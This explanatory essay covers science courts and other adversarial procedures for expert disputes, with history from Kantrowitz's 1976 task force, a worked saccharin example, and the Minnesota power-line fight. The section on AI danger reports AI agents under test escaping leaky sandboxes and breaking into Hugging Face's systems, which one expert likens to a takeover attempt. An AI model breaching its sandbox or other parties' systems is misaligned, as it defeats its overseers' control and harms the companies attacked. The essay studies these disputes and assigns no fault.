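# Science courts and adversarial review of contested technical questions, including disputes over AI danger

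## Disputes between experts and the procedures for handling them

Science courts and adversarial reviews are procedures for handling technical disputes between qualified experts when someone has to act before the experts agree. Opposing experts challenge each other's claims under set rules, in front of judges, readers or only one another. The hope is that a claim that survives an informed challenge deserves more trust than one nobody challenged. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the best-known proposal, the science court, in the 1960s.

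The minister, regulator or company board that must act on a disputed technical question usually cannot weigh the evidence unaided. Eugene Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, described a growing agreement during the Reagan years that policymakers lack the expertise to judge complex technical data. Counting the experts on each side does not help them much either. The sociologist Allan Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalled that in the 1970s the New York Times ran an advertisement listing hundreds of scientists against nuclear power and, on another day, one listing hundreds in favour. He wrote that expertise then looked no more reliable to him and the rest of the public than psychiatric testimony in a courtroom.

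### The dispute over AI danger

Credentials can't settle a dispute when experts on both sides have them, as they do in the dispute over AI danger. Paul Christiano co-invented a training technique that was key to ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures he gave in Toronto that November, which open with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person would have about as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

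Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he argued in Seoul on 12 October that present systems are not clever enough to control people, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly.

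Both men have looked at an event from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their makers had asked, that the sandboxes (the sealed environments for such tests) were leaky, and that the incident was preventable. Christiano holds that the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were the ambition and the view of humans as obstacles. These accounts are largely compatible as descriptions of what happened. The men disagree about what comes next. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, once AI automates AI research, while LeCun expects gradual change. That looks like a crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the main question.

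A third position is that nobody has a sound method for putting a probability on human extinction from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in 2026. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate asteroid impacts partly because the physics is known. Extinction from AI has neither a comparable record nor a reliable theory, so any estimate is a guess. Christiano largely agrees, saying that there is no quantitative model or reference class to consult and that any figure expresses somebody's opinion. He nevertheless wants immediate action, while Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a better explanation than a guess. Part of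 the dispute is therefore over how much proof a government needs before it acts, and expertise in computer science gives nobody special standing on that question.

### The usual remedy and Kantrowitz's complaint

Governments mostly respond to such disputes by appointing a single panel of specialists that deliberates and issues a joint report. One example is the United Nations' International Scientific Panel on AI, which dates from 2025. This arrangement has merits because members read the same evidence and can change their minds in private without losing face, and the decision-maker gets one document instead of many partisan ones.

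A joint expert panel has difficulty where its members disagree. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still differ. On the extrapolations, a panel can print both views, soften the wording until everyone will sign, or say little, and readers of the joint report cannot always tell which it did. For example, The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial by Bloomberg, cites three expert reports as evidence that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". That may well be true, but the lack of agreement that a catastrophe is likely does not mean experts agree it is unlikely. Policymakers need to know why the experts disagree.

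Kantrowitz had a more basic objection, which concerned the committee members themselves. *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995) responded to a US government report, issued under Vice President Al Gore, that doubted whether anyone could separate scientific from policy issues and recommended that agencies create science advisory boards. "Whose values will they represent?" Kantrowitz asked. He thought that scientists bring their commitments and their funding needs into the committee room. As evidence, he quoted a president of the National Academy of Sciences, a main supplier of facts to the government, who had called raising money for basic research his most important activity. Committee members who speak only through a joint report do not have to answer questions in public. Kantrowitz proposed a norm that scientists who address the public or officials on a policy matter should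 be ready to do so, including when the questions come from expert opponents.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk made a similar observation in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), saying that scientists constantly argue among themselves but that advisory systems discourage them from arguing directly in front of the public.

Kantrowitz's complaint about accountability is stronger than his complaint about bias. Opposing advocates also have prior commitments, usually stronger ones than committee members have, and a public hearing only ensures that someone present has a reason to point them out. His own essay shows such commitments. It argues for keeping facts apart from values, but it also treats warnings about global warming as a case of scientists overselling and likens Gore's outlook to a return to religious control. The essay would have been better if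 a climate scientist had been given a right of reply.

### Four alternatives

Broadly, an adversarial procedure is any process with formal rules in which named people argue opposite sides of a question. The main variants differ in who argues, who decides and what the process produces.

In a science court, opposing scientists would argue over disputed facts at a public hearing before a panel of scientist-judges. Each side has an advocate to present its case, whom a 1976 US government task force called a case manager, and a referee enforces the rules without deciding the question. The judges rule only on factual claims worded so that evidence could show them false, and they do not recommend policy. In Mazur's example, they might decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but not whether the electricity is worth the cancers. The court produces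 a list of facts that both sides accept, a list of claims still in dispute, and the judges' findings on the disputed claims. In Pamuk's version, a randomly selected jury of citizens, instead of a panel of judges, hears the scientists and then chooses between two policy positions.

In competitive analysis, a second team examines the same evidence to see whether it reaches a different conclusion. The CIA tried this in 1976, when a group of outside experts, Team B, wrote its own assessment of Soviet strategic forces alongside the agency's. The teams argue mostly through their reports, and the official who commissioned them decides what to believe. Differences between the reports show how far the conclusion depends on who did the analysis.

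In a red-team and blue-team review, a red team attacks an existing written assessment and a blue team, often its original authors, defends it in published rounds. The review does not require a judge. Readers get the assessment with a record of the objections and replies, and the authors may revise the text.

Adversarial collaboration requires the most from the disputants. They jointly design a study or forecast that both sides accept in advance as a test of their disagreement. The result then settles the dispute, to the extent that anything does. The disputants usually publish a joint paper, sometimes with separate comments on what the result means.

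Some related practices have confusingly similar names. Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the favoured view whether or not they believe the argument, whereas Kantrowitz wanted advocates who believed their case. AI red teaming means probing an AI system for faults, while a red-team review challenges a written assessment. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Experiments on AI debate provide evidence about whether opposing advocates help a judge at all.

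### Settling a question and adjudicating it fairly

People who call for a science court often want it both to settle a question and to adjudicate it fairly. Settling a question means reaching the right answer. Adjudicating it fairly means reaching an outcome that the losers can accept as the product of a proper hearing, even if they still think it wrong. Criminal courts routinely do the second without the first, because an acquittal ends the case without establishing that the defendant is innocent. The reverse happens when an official decides alone and gets the answer right but persuades nobody.

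Many disputes cannot be settled in time. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word trans-science for questions that can be put in scientific form but that science cannot answer. Questions that science could answer with more data also seem to be common. Mazur ran the opening stages of one trial hearing, on power lines, and knew of several that Kantrowitz had held at universities. Mazur reported that the few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could resolve with existing knowledge. This evidence comes from a handful of exercises whose organisers favoured science courts, but the finding is easier to believe because it runs contrary to their own hopes for judges.

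Waiting does not separate moderate alarm about AI from calm very well. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at 50% and another puts it at 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, the first had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by only about two to one. A takeover would favour the first by fifty to one, but a hearing would then be of little use. The disputants would do better to look for narrower claims that evidence can test sooner.

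Fair adjudication matters most when a dispute can't be settled and a decision will still burden someone. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open releases of AI models, which burden the people and companies that benefit from those models. They invoke the liberal principle that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Although a hearing cannot make a speculative belief less speculative, it can give those who lose by the decision a public answer to their best arguments, which a probability estimate alone does not provide.

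The two aims can also conflict within a single procedure. Equal time for each side looks fair to the parties, but if 19 out of 20 specialists hold one view, two evenly matched advocates will make the field look evenly divided to a lay audience. Conversely, privacy may help a panel think honestly, but outsiders then cannot tell whether anyone put their case.

### Yardsticks

Such a procedure can do well or badly on five counts: accuracy, narrowing of disagreement, perceived fairness, use by decision-makers, and cost and time.

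Accuracy is the hardest to measure, because organisers use these procedures when they do not know the answer. Sometimes the answer becomes known later, as when archives open or the date of a forecast arrives. Otherwise the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer and the judges do not.

Narrowing of disagreement is easier to observe, because the disputed claims can be listed at the start and again at the end. Before Mazur's power-line exercise, scientists who warned of a hazard and scientists who saw none had testified in the same hearings over three years without comparing their positions directly. After a single exchange of written claims, criticisms and revisions, some disagreements had disappeared because one side reworded a claim or had misread the other. This took little effort, but a shorter list can result from vaguer wording, and opponents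 can come to agree on a mistake.

Perceived fairness has to be measured by asking the participants, above all the losers, and the groups they represent. Willingness to take part is a poor measure of it. In every trial Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be prodded into one, which suggests that both were thinking about their own advantage.

Use by decision-makers means that somebody with authority relied on the result, or at least had to respond to it. Use does not prove quality, because an official can rely on a bad report or quote one sentence of a good one, and a sound hearing may come after people have stopped paying attention to the dispute.

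A hearing takes money and takes up the time of the few people who know the subject. It also causes delay, which tends to favour whoever prefers the status quo. Christiano thinks there is meaningful risk within six to twelve months, so a hearing that takes two years to organise would amount to a decision against him. LeCun could also object to a pause that lasted until the judges reported. Anyone who sets up a procedure on AI danger has to decide what happens in the meantime, and neither side will regard that choice as neutral.

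## How the science court was meant to work

Kantrowitz set out his plan in the journal Science in 1967, under the title *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment*. He had in mind what he called mixed decisions, in which a government must weigh new science together with political and moral considerations, and must do so before scientists reach a consensus. The legal scholar Andrew Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, finds three rules in the article:

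- Separate the scientific part of the decision from the political and moral part, so that the science gets a hearing of its own.
- Separate the judge from the advocate. Kantrowitz thought that anyone who has to argue for one option lacks the objectivity to choose between them.
- Publish the result. Other people can then use it in similar decisions, and the public can hold the judges to account.

The article provoked little debate, perhaps because none of these rules requires a trial. A committee could follow all of them if its members had taken no side and kept to facts.

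Kantrowitz returned to the subject in 1975 in *Controlling Technology Democratically*, published in the magazine American Scientist. He kept the three rules and added two features that made the plan resemble a court. Each advocate could now cross-examine the other side to expose weaknesses in its case. Because so much depended on the judges, he also wanted a standing body of them, "a group of distinguished people who will devote themselves to scientific judgment".

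In 1972 Weinberg also recommended adversarial debate for trans-scientific questions. In 1973 Mazur, who did not yet know of Kantrowitz's article, proposed that disagreeing experts confront each other before scientifically competent judges from outside their field. He thought opponents' tendency to drive each other to extremes might even help, by bringing out the contrast between their positions. The physicist Hans Bethe pointed him to Kantrowitz, who incorporated Mazur's work into his own proposal.

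Weinberg wanted adversarial debate for questions that science cannot answer, while Kantrowitz wanted it for factual questions, for which scientists already have experiments and peer review. The science court borrowed from the courts because officials have to decide by some date, whereas scientists can wait forever for a correct answer, as Martin pointed out in *Can Government Deal with Science?* (1979). Courts produce answers that are reasonably reliable and final for one dispute. Martin, a law professor who supported a test of the plan, also valued cross-examination, because scholars so often reach opposite results without answering each other's arguments.

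Real courts were not an encouraging model. The year before Kantrowitz's first article, as Jurs recounts, the legal scholar Harold Korn wrote that the judicial system has "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results", and he identified the parties' use of their own experts as among its weaknesses. Martin attributed the worst faults of trials to social, political and historical causes that the designers of a new institution might avoid. In 1976 a government task force tried to avoid them with a written procedure that is more careful than the word "court" suggests.

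### The procedure of 1976, step by step

Mazur called Kantrowitz the most effective and best-connected entrepreneur he had known. Kantrowitz got President Gerald Ford's administration to set up a task force on the idea within a presidential advisory group, which he chaired. He published its interim report in Science in August 1976 with Donald Kennedy, a Stanford biologist, and Frederick Seitz, the president of Rockefeller University (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976, *The Science Court Experiment*). Mazur, who also joined the task force, recalled that he and Kantrowitz had written most of the draft and that the editor of Science printed it without peer review.

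Martin's sample question concerned the artificial sweetener saccharin, which is a good example of how the steps fit together. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin after rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. No science court ever heard the case, so the documents described below are reconstructions. They follow the Task Force's rules and the arguments of the time, but their wording is illustrative.

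The procedure starts when a scientific disagreement holds up a decision that a government body has to make. That body sponsors and pays for the hearing, although the Task Force wanted the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to pay for the first trial. *Advisory group recommends test of science court* (Physics Today, 1976) lists nuclear reactor safety, pesticides and the effect of fluorocarbons on the ozone layer as possible subjects. Somebody then has to turn the issue into factual questions, a step that many critics thought impossible to do cleanly. In the saccharin example, the issue is whether to ban it, which the court may not address. Martin's factual question is whether saccharin causes cancer in humans and, if so, to what degree and under what circumstances. The opening document would state that question, name the FDA as the deciding body, and give the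 date by which it needs an answer.

The court then invites interested groups to propose cases, and chooses a case manager for each side much as agencies choose contractors. For saccharin, scientists from a consumer organisation might bid to argue that it endangers people, and a team with links to soft-drink makers might bid for the other side. Each bid would name the case manager and expert witnesses, outline the claims and give a budget.

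A science court has at least three judges, whom Banks (1980) describes as competent, impartial scientists from fields adjacent to the dispute but not involved in it. Kantrowitz hoped that such people would bring fewer preconceived opinions than specialists, though critics doubted that neutral judges existed at all. In the saccharin case, the rule would exclude anyone who had tested sweeteners for cancer, but it might admit a biostatistician, a kidney physiologist and a toxicologist who works on metals. In the version that Physics Today described in May 1976, the opposing advocates chose the judges. By August, according to Jurs, the Task Force had given the choice to scientific agencies working together. One advantage of the May version is that a losing side finds it harder to reject judges it helped to choose. A referee with no stake in the dispute runs the proceedings.

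The case managers next exchange written statements of fact. The judges check that these contain no value preferences, so "saccharin is not safe enough to sell" would go back to its author, because it depends on how much risk people should accept. Each manager then accepts or challenges the other's statements one by one. Mazur thought that the list of accepted facts was the most important thing the Task Force added to the earlier designs, since it is useful to an official before anyone has argued in front of the judges. The exchange on saccharin might have produced something like this:

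| Statement | Proposed by | Reply | Place in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rats on a diet of 5% saccharin develop more bladder tumours than rats on the same diet without it. | Hazard side | Accepted | Facts that both sides accept |
| 2. An impurity left over from manufacture, and not saccharin itself, caused the rats' tumours. | Industry side | Challenged | Finding: the evidence is against it |
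| 3. People who use saccharin get bladder cancer more often than similar people who do not. | Hazard side | Challenged | No finding possible: studies of users disagree |
| 4. One diet drink a day adds 4 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of bladder cancer. | Hazard side | Challenged | No finding possible: the figure depends on an untested assumption |

The public hearing covers only the statements still in dispute, here 2, 3 and 4. Both sides call witnesses, and each manager may cross-examine the other side's witnesses. On statement 2, the manager for the hazard side would ask the industry's witness what happened to rats that ate the impurity alone. Canadian researchers had run that test and found no extra tumours, which would probably refute the statement quickly.

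In May 1976 the Task Force was still debating how much of the procedure should be oral. Kantrowitz told Physics Today that the issues would be dramatic enough "without the petty drama of verbal clashes", and that written argument would leave little room for such clashes. He expected to run a series of trials with different mixtures of speech and writing. He did not mention there that writing also gives a witness with a weak answer time to compose an evasive one.

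Cross-examination would serve a different purpose for statement 4, whose figure is an extrapolation because nobody had fed people 5% saccharin for a lifetime. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the rats' diet gave an extra tumour to 20% of them and that a person's diet contains one five-hundredth as much saccharin. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, the person's extra risk is 20% divided by 500, or 4 in 10,000. If risk falls with the square of the dose, the divisor is 250,000 and the extra risk is less than one in a million. The rat experiment is consistent with both assumptions, but among 200 million people the first gives about 80,000 cancers and the second about 160.

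Martin warned that when a model needs a value nobody knows, the person who fills it in is quietly making a policy decision about how to proceed without that knowledge. He wanted any procedure to identify such assumptions for the policymaker and show how they affect the certainty of the answer. A capable opponent will usually ask which curve the other side used, which is one of the better arguments for including an opponent.

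The judges' final report lists the statements that nobody contested, their findings on contested statements, and the points on which the evidence allows no finding. They may also suggest research, for instance on how saccharin causes tumours in rats, but they do not advise the FDA on the ban. In an exchange of letters in Physics Today that summer, Hurwitz and Kantrowitz agreed that this restraint was necessary, and Kantrowitz wrote that value-laden statements would destroy the court's influence.

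In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens, after research had traced the rats' tumours to a process that does not seem to occur in people. A report like the one above would have held up, mainly because it left the question about people open. But such a report is much easier to write with hindsight, and judges in 1977 who wanted to help the FDA might well have picked one of the two curves.

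### From Leesburg to the Carter administration

In September 1976 the Task Force held a public meeting on its plan in Leesburg, Virginia. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department sponsored it, and about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters came. Jurs shows that accounts of the mood differ. Kantrowitz thought the meeting mostly endorsed the proposal, with notable exceptions, and a report in BioScience put the opponents clearly in the minority. Nature's correspondent described a "mélange of speculation" in which nobody really decided anything. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the best-known critic, but Mazur watched her and Kantrowitz charm each other until she endorsed a trial run.

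Mead endorsed an experiment, which is easier to support than a permanent court. Mazur strongly favoured a test but was agnostic about the institution. The endorsement that made news in January 1977 also needs careful reading. Jurs writes that 28 scientific organisations backed the plan, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society. But the New York Times headline he cites refers to 28 "leaders", and Mazur also recalls that the societies' leaders endorsed it. The difference matters because a society's president can sign a statement without asking the members.

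The plan seemed close to a trial run. Ford and Carter had both endorsed the principle before the November 1976 election. After Leesburg, Kantrowitz believed the plan lacked only money from the National Science Foundation, and by January Business Week was reporting that the foundation was getting ready to accept bids. Once Carter took office, the plan for a full federal test faded without any announcement.

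Mazur's explanation is that the new White House was not hostile but had other priorities. Kantrowitz thought that politicians and scientists in Washington paid lip service to new procedures but were "unwilling to aid in creating an institution that might not be easy to control". He may have been right about some of them, though inventors often explain a rejection this way. A simpler weakness was that in May 1976 the Task Force had a nearly complete procedure but no issue to try and no timetable. Nobody who faced a decision had asked for a hearing, and Environmental Science & Technology headlined its article that year "Science Court: An Idea in Search of a Need". The plan also relied heavily on one man's access to one administration.

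Interest in the idea lasted a few years. The governor of Minnesota offered a science court to the two sides in a fight over a power line, but they never agreed to take part. Kantrowitz, the plan's chief advocate, claimed two smaller successes. He said the threat of a science court, without a hearing, had brought together the parties in a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their recommendation. He also said the federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

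By 1979 Martin was arguing that a court on the scale of the Task Force's plan suited only a few questions of great national importance. He wanted existing agencies to use cheaper versions of the procedure, and he understood that Kantrowitz had also begun to stress procedure over institutions. Introducing a collection of papers on the subject in *The Science Court Is Dead*, Field (1993) wrote that the marketplace for social innovation had so far largely rejected Kantrowitz's invention.

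### The charge of authoritarianism

The most serious charge against the court was that it would silence dissent, and critics made it before the interim report appeared. Barry Commoner, who chaired the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At Leesburg, critics asked whether less prominent scientists could challenge the pronouncements of a supreme court of science. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin feared that readers would treat its decisions as definitive and overlook the caveats. Others thought researchers with a minority view would lose their funding once judges had ruled against them. At the extreme, critics brought up Orwell's *1984* and the trial of Galileo.

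The name added to the proposal's problems. Kantrowitz disliked "science court" and usually spoke of an Institution for Scientific Judgment, but that name was too clumsy to catch on. The journalist Daniel Greenberg used the shorter name in February 1976, in an article that Mazur considered snide, and the New York Times followed with a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Mazur complained that the name suggested a return to Galileo's time, when authorities could dictate that the sun revolved around the earth, whereas the Task Force wanted to make the factual basis of policy more objective.

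Kantrowitz answered that the court's findings would be advisory and bind nobody. It would stay out of policy, and anyone could read the published result and dispute it. He also expected the public to trust it more than another panel of experts, which opponents could dismiss as biased towards the establishment. This limits the court's formal power but not its influence, which seems to have been the critics' main concern. In *Contemplating a Science Court*, Garfield described the problem as a dilemma. If the court's judgment carried more weight than Kantrowitz intended, it could crowd out the moral and political side of a debate. If it carried too little, the court would be no different from any other advisory panel, and he found it hard to imagine the losers giving up the dispute.

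A single expert body faces the same dilemma, since a joint report can also discourage dissent. A science court at least puts the losing side's evidence and objections, and the winners' answers, on the public record, where later researchers can use them. Nelkin identified a more plausible danger, which is that a newspaper could turn statement 1 into "Science court finds that saccharin causes cancer" and leave out that the finding was in rats and that the effect on people was still an open question. The three-part report protects against this only as long as readers keep the parts separate.

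Mazur eventually proposed a more radical change, leaving out the judges. The disputes that remained after the small trials had all proved unanswerable, so he expected judges to add little. The two sides, with a referee's help, could write down clearly what they agreed on and what they did not. Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, had proposed something similar in the 1970s, called a conflict-clarifying conference. The parties produce a single paper that addresses each disagreement in the same language and explains why they could not reach consensus.

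Without judges, there is no supreme court to fear, but there are also no findings on which claims the evidence has settled. Suppose the industry's case manager had kept insisting on statement 2 after hearing about the rats that ate only the impurity. A paper without findings would list both that claim and the question of whether saccharin harms people as disputed, although the evidence had largely settled only the first. Scroggin's requirement that both sides explain themselves would help an attentive reader with some training see the difference, but the official who commissioned the procedure usually lacks that training, which is why they wanted help.

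## Choosing a question that can be judged and getting both sides to take part

In the saccharin example, judges could have ruled on whether an impurity caused the rats' tumours, but not on how many cancers one diet drink a day would cause. Both look like ordinary questions of fact, so the organisers of a hearing have to tell them apart early. Otherwise the court may hear only questions it can't answer and have no findings to report.

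### Questions that science cannot answer

Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the standard account of unanswerable questions, gives the example of low-dose radiation. High-dose experiments show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators accepted at the time, should raise the rate by half a percent. Testing that directly would take about eight billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, and still 195 million at 60%.

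His other main example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by tracing each chain of failures they can think of and combining the known failure rates of the components. Weinberg distrusted the result, partly because nobody can prove that the list of chains is complete. The estimated probability is also too small to check by observation. At one accident per ten million reactor-years, a thousand reactors running for ten thousand years would produce about one accident.

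He applied the word trans-science broadly, including to predictions about particular people, such as what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis, and to choices about which research most deserves money. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction matters to an organiser because a court can recommend research on the second kind. The claims left unresolved after Mazur's trials were usually of that kind, since the obstacle was mostly a lack of suitable data.

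Weinberg wanted ordinary scientific methods for questions that research can settle, adversarial hearings for trans-scientific ones, and politics for questions of value. The supersonic airliner, which the United States had recently debated, raised all three kinds of question. He thought the link between sunlight and skin cancer was settled and needed no hearing, the effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was uncertain enough for a hearing to be useful, and whether to build the aircraft was up to politicians.

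A hearing on an unanswerable question can still establish that it is unanswerable. Weinberg recalled a bitter argument over low-level radiation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin warned of the danger, nuclear scientists opposed them, and neither side would admit that nobody could settle the question. Scientists with a position to defend find this hard to admit, and Weinberg thought an adversarial procedure could make them admit it. That seems right, but an organiser who expects no other result should keep the hearing short and cheap. The money is better spent on questions where evidence exists and the two sides have never compared their interpretations of it.

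### Whether facts can be separated from values

Some critics thought the search for purely factual questions was hopeless. Jurs recounts that Earl Callen, a professor at American University, argued in a letter to Science just before the Leesburg meeting that nobody could separate facts from the rest of an issue so easily. Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, soon asked whether the choice of the significant questions was independent of political and value judgments, and answered, "In general it is not." He also thought that separating the facts from the rest of an issue would be undesirable even if it were possible, because considerations beyond the facts make the facts important.

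Mazur called the objection a red herring. He granted that all human discourse involves some evaluation, but he wanted to remove only the blatant policy preferences that lead supporters and opponents of a project to report different facts. He would leave in values that everyone in the dispute shares and values too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, both sides in a dispute over a nuclear plant think cancer is bad, so a statement of how many cancers the plant will cause favours neither. He reported that he and his colleagues had never had a serious problem separating the two kinds of question.

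This answers Callen well but Casper only weakly. Each statement on a list can be free of policy preferences while the list as a whole favours one side because of what someone chose to leave out. Mazur's example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemical waste had leaked. One can ask whether the chemicals made residents ill without taking a view on what to do about it. But a resident might have cared more about whether officials had known of the leak, which is also a factual question. A sponsor can reduce this problem by letting both sides propose questions and publishing any it rejects, with its reasons.

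### Trials of the wording

The best-documented trial is an exchange of letters that Mazur refereed from Syracuse University, about whether the electric and magnetic fields around high-voltage power lines in New York State endangered health. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* describes the exchange. Mazur wrote it with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and were the main scientific critics of the lines. One side therefore helped to write the account, though Mazur says he acted independently of them during the exchange.

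He wrote to them and to four experts who thought the lines were safe, asking for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker sent one, and most of the other experts criticised its three statements as vague and untestable.

| Statement in the first list | Why nobody could refute it |
|---|---|
| Fields of this type can cause biological effects in people. | "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and an opponent would have to prove that the fields cannot have any. |
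| Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects. | Nothing fixes how probable "likely" is. |
| Nobody can show that any of these likely effects is harmless. | An opponent would have to prove that no hazard exists. |

The revised list specified 765-kilovolt lines and exposure as short as five years. The claim was that people with such exposure would be more likely to differ from an unexposed group in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. The list gave commonly measured indicators for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A study comparing the two groups could now count against the claim.

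One of the experts on the other side wrote that the revision remained "almost impossible to judge", and asked for the strength of the field and a complete list of indicators, since otherwise its authors could answer any negative result by proposing another measurement. The revision also listed 18 indicators without specifying how many had to differ. If researchers tested each separately at the usual 5% significance level, and the indicators were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would differ by luck alone.

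Two other experts found the list specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment. Mazur later summarised this as general agreement that the wording was much improved, which somewhat overstates the response. He stopped there because he thought he had shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues. The exchange also cleared up Marino and Becker's mistaken belief that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible. He told Mazur that he did not think this.

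Precise numbers do not guarantee a testable claim. A scientist who opposed the supersonic airliner proposed that a science court consider whether there had been enough evidence in 1971 to establish "probable cause" that 1.8 million tons of nitrogen oxides a year would reduce the ozone layer by a global average of "up to 20 percent". Mazur, writing with Marino and Becker, points out that any reduction at all would make the second phrase true. The claim would hold even if the aircraft removed a thousandth of a percent of the ozone, which is too little to justify grounding them. To refute it, the other side would have to show either no reduction or one above 20 percent, and the latter would hardly support the case for the airliner. If the scientist had written "at least 5 percent", evidence of a smaller loss would have refuted the claim.

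The reverse problem affects anyone who defends a product. If an opponent of apple juice claimed that drinking five gallons a year harms people, judges could not reject the claim without evidence on every possible illness. They could report only that they had found no harm, which a suspicious reader could take as grounds for doubt. Statistical terms can mislead too. If a claim predicts "significantly" more cancers and the study finds a p-value of 0.06, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, the claim technically fails even though the result suggests that the increase is real.

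Marino and Becker's account with Mazur does not blame such wording mainly on dishonesty. An expert with few resources who opposes an established position tends to state a view in a way that gives opponents little to attack. The referee has to talk both sides out of this, which is difficult because a referee cannot punish anyone for refusing.

Kantrowitz ran a few fuller hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the health effects of Love Canal and on whether President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence could work. Mazur writes that they were run like college seminars, with a ban on policy arguments, and that the students, professors and members of the public who came mostly found them educational. He also concedes that they lacked the rigour he had hoped for. Nobody could lose a power line or a defence contract as a result of these hearings, so they tested whether cooperative people can keep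 to factual questions but not whether people with something to lose will take part.

### Minnesota, 1977–78

The best chance to find out came in Minnesota, where two power cooperatives planned to bring in electricity from coal burned in North Dakota, on a 400-kilovolt line ending at a converting station west of Minneapolis. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981), the line would run 170 miles through the state on 659 towers and cross land belonging to 476 owners.

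Opposition began in 1974. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, farmers complained that the towers, about 180 feet high, would interfere with irrigation and crop spraying, that the estimate of the need for electricity was inflated, and that the line might harm the health of people and livestock. Several counties refused permits or put off deciding. A state council then took over the decision, rejected the health claims and approved construction. On 30 September 1977 the state's Supreme Court upheld the approval, and work began on 1 November.

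Governor Rudy Perpich had brought in a mediator from the American Arbitration Association early in 1977, but the first session between the two sides ended in an impasse. He also proposed a science court. The fullest description of his terms is in *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp 1980), a partisan account by Alice Tripp, one of the protesting farmers, who ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary. She writes that the court would have considered health and safety but would have had no legal power. The farmers would have had to stop protesting while construction continued, and the line would have been built before the court reported.

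The farmers wanted an inquiry into many aspects of the line, and a halt to construction while it took place. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's chronology, the opponents agreed on 15 December 1977 to demand a science court from the governor, and five days later decided to support one only if construction stopped. The cooperatives would not accept a halt. In January 1978 Perpich authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to one county to control the protests, and Jurs dates the end of the proposal to that spring. The line went into commercial service in August 1979. Vandals brought down sixteen of its towers between 1978 and 1983 by cutting through their legs.

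Both refusals made sense. The cooperatives already had their permits and a unanimous court ruling, and the estimated cost of the whole project had risen from $537 million to nearly $1.2 billion. A halt would have added to that cost, and a favourable report would have gained them little. The farmers were asked to give up their only remaining means of pressure in return for advice that would arrive too late to use. An offer in 1974, before the counties and the state had decided, would have had a better chance, but the Task Force had not yet written a procedure to offer.

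A hearing would probably have narrowed the health dispute. Tripp cites Marino's research as evidence of danger, but Marino's claims in the Syracuse exchange were about alternating fields, and the Minnesota line carried direct current, which produces a steady field. A first exchange of written statements would have exposed this difference. Opponents of the line also worried about ozone and electrically charged air particles, so their case did not depend on Marino. The hearing would not have dealt with whether the state needed the electricity, or why the route crossed good farmland and avoided wildlife areas.

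Jurs reports that Kantrowitz thought people in Minnesota had only threatened to use the procedure and never actually used it, and that supporters blamed the failure on the late stage of the dispute. Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone treated the failure as proof that the idea would never work. Neither account was neutral, since Kantrowitz was defending his invention and Casper was Tripp's running mate in 1978.

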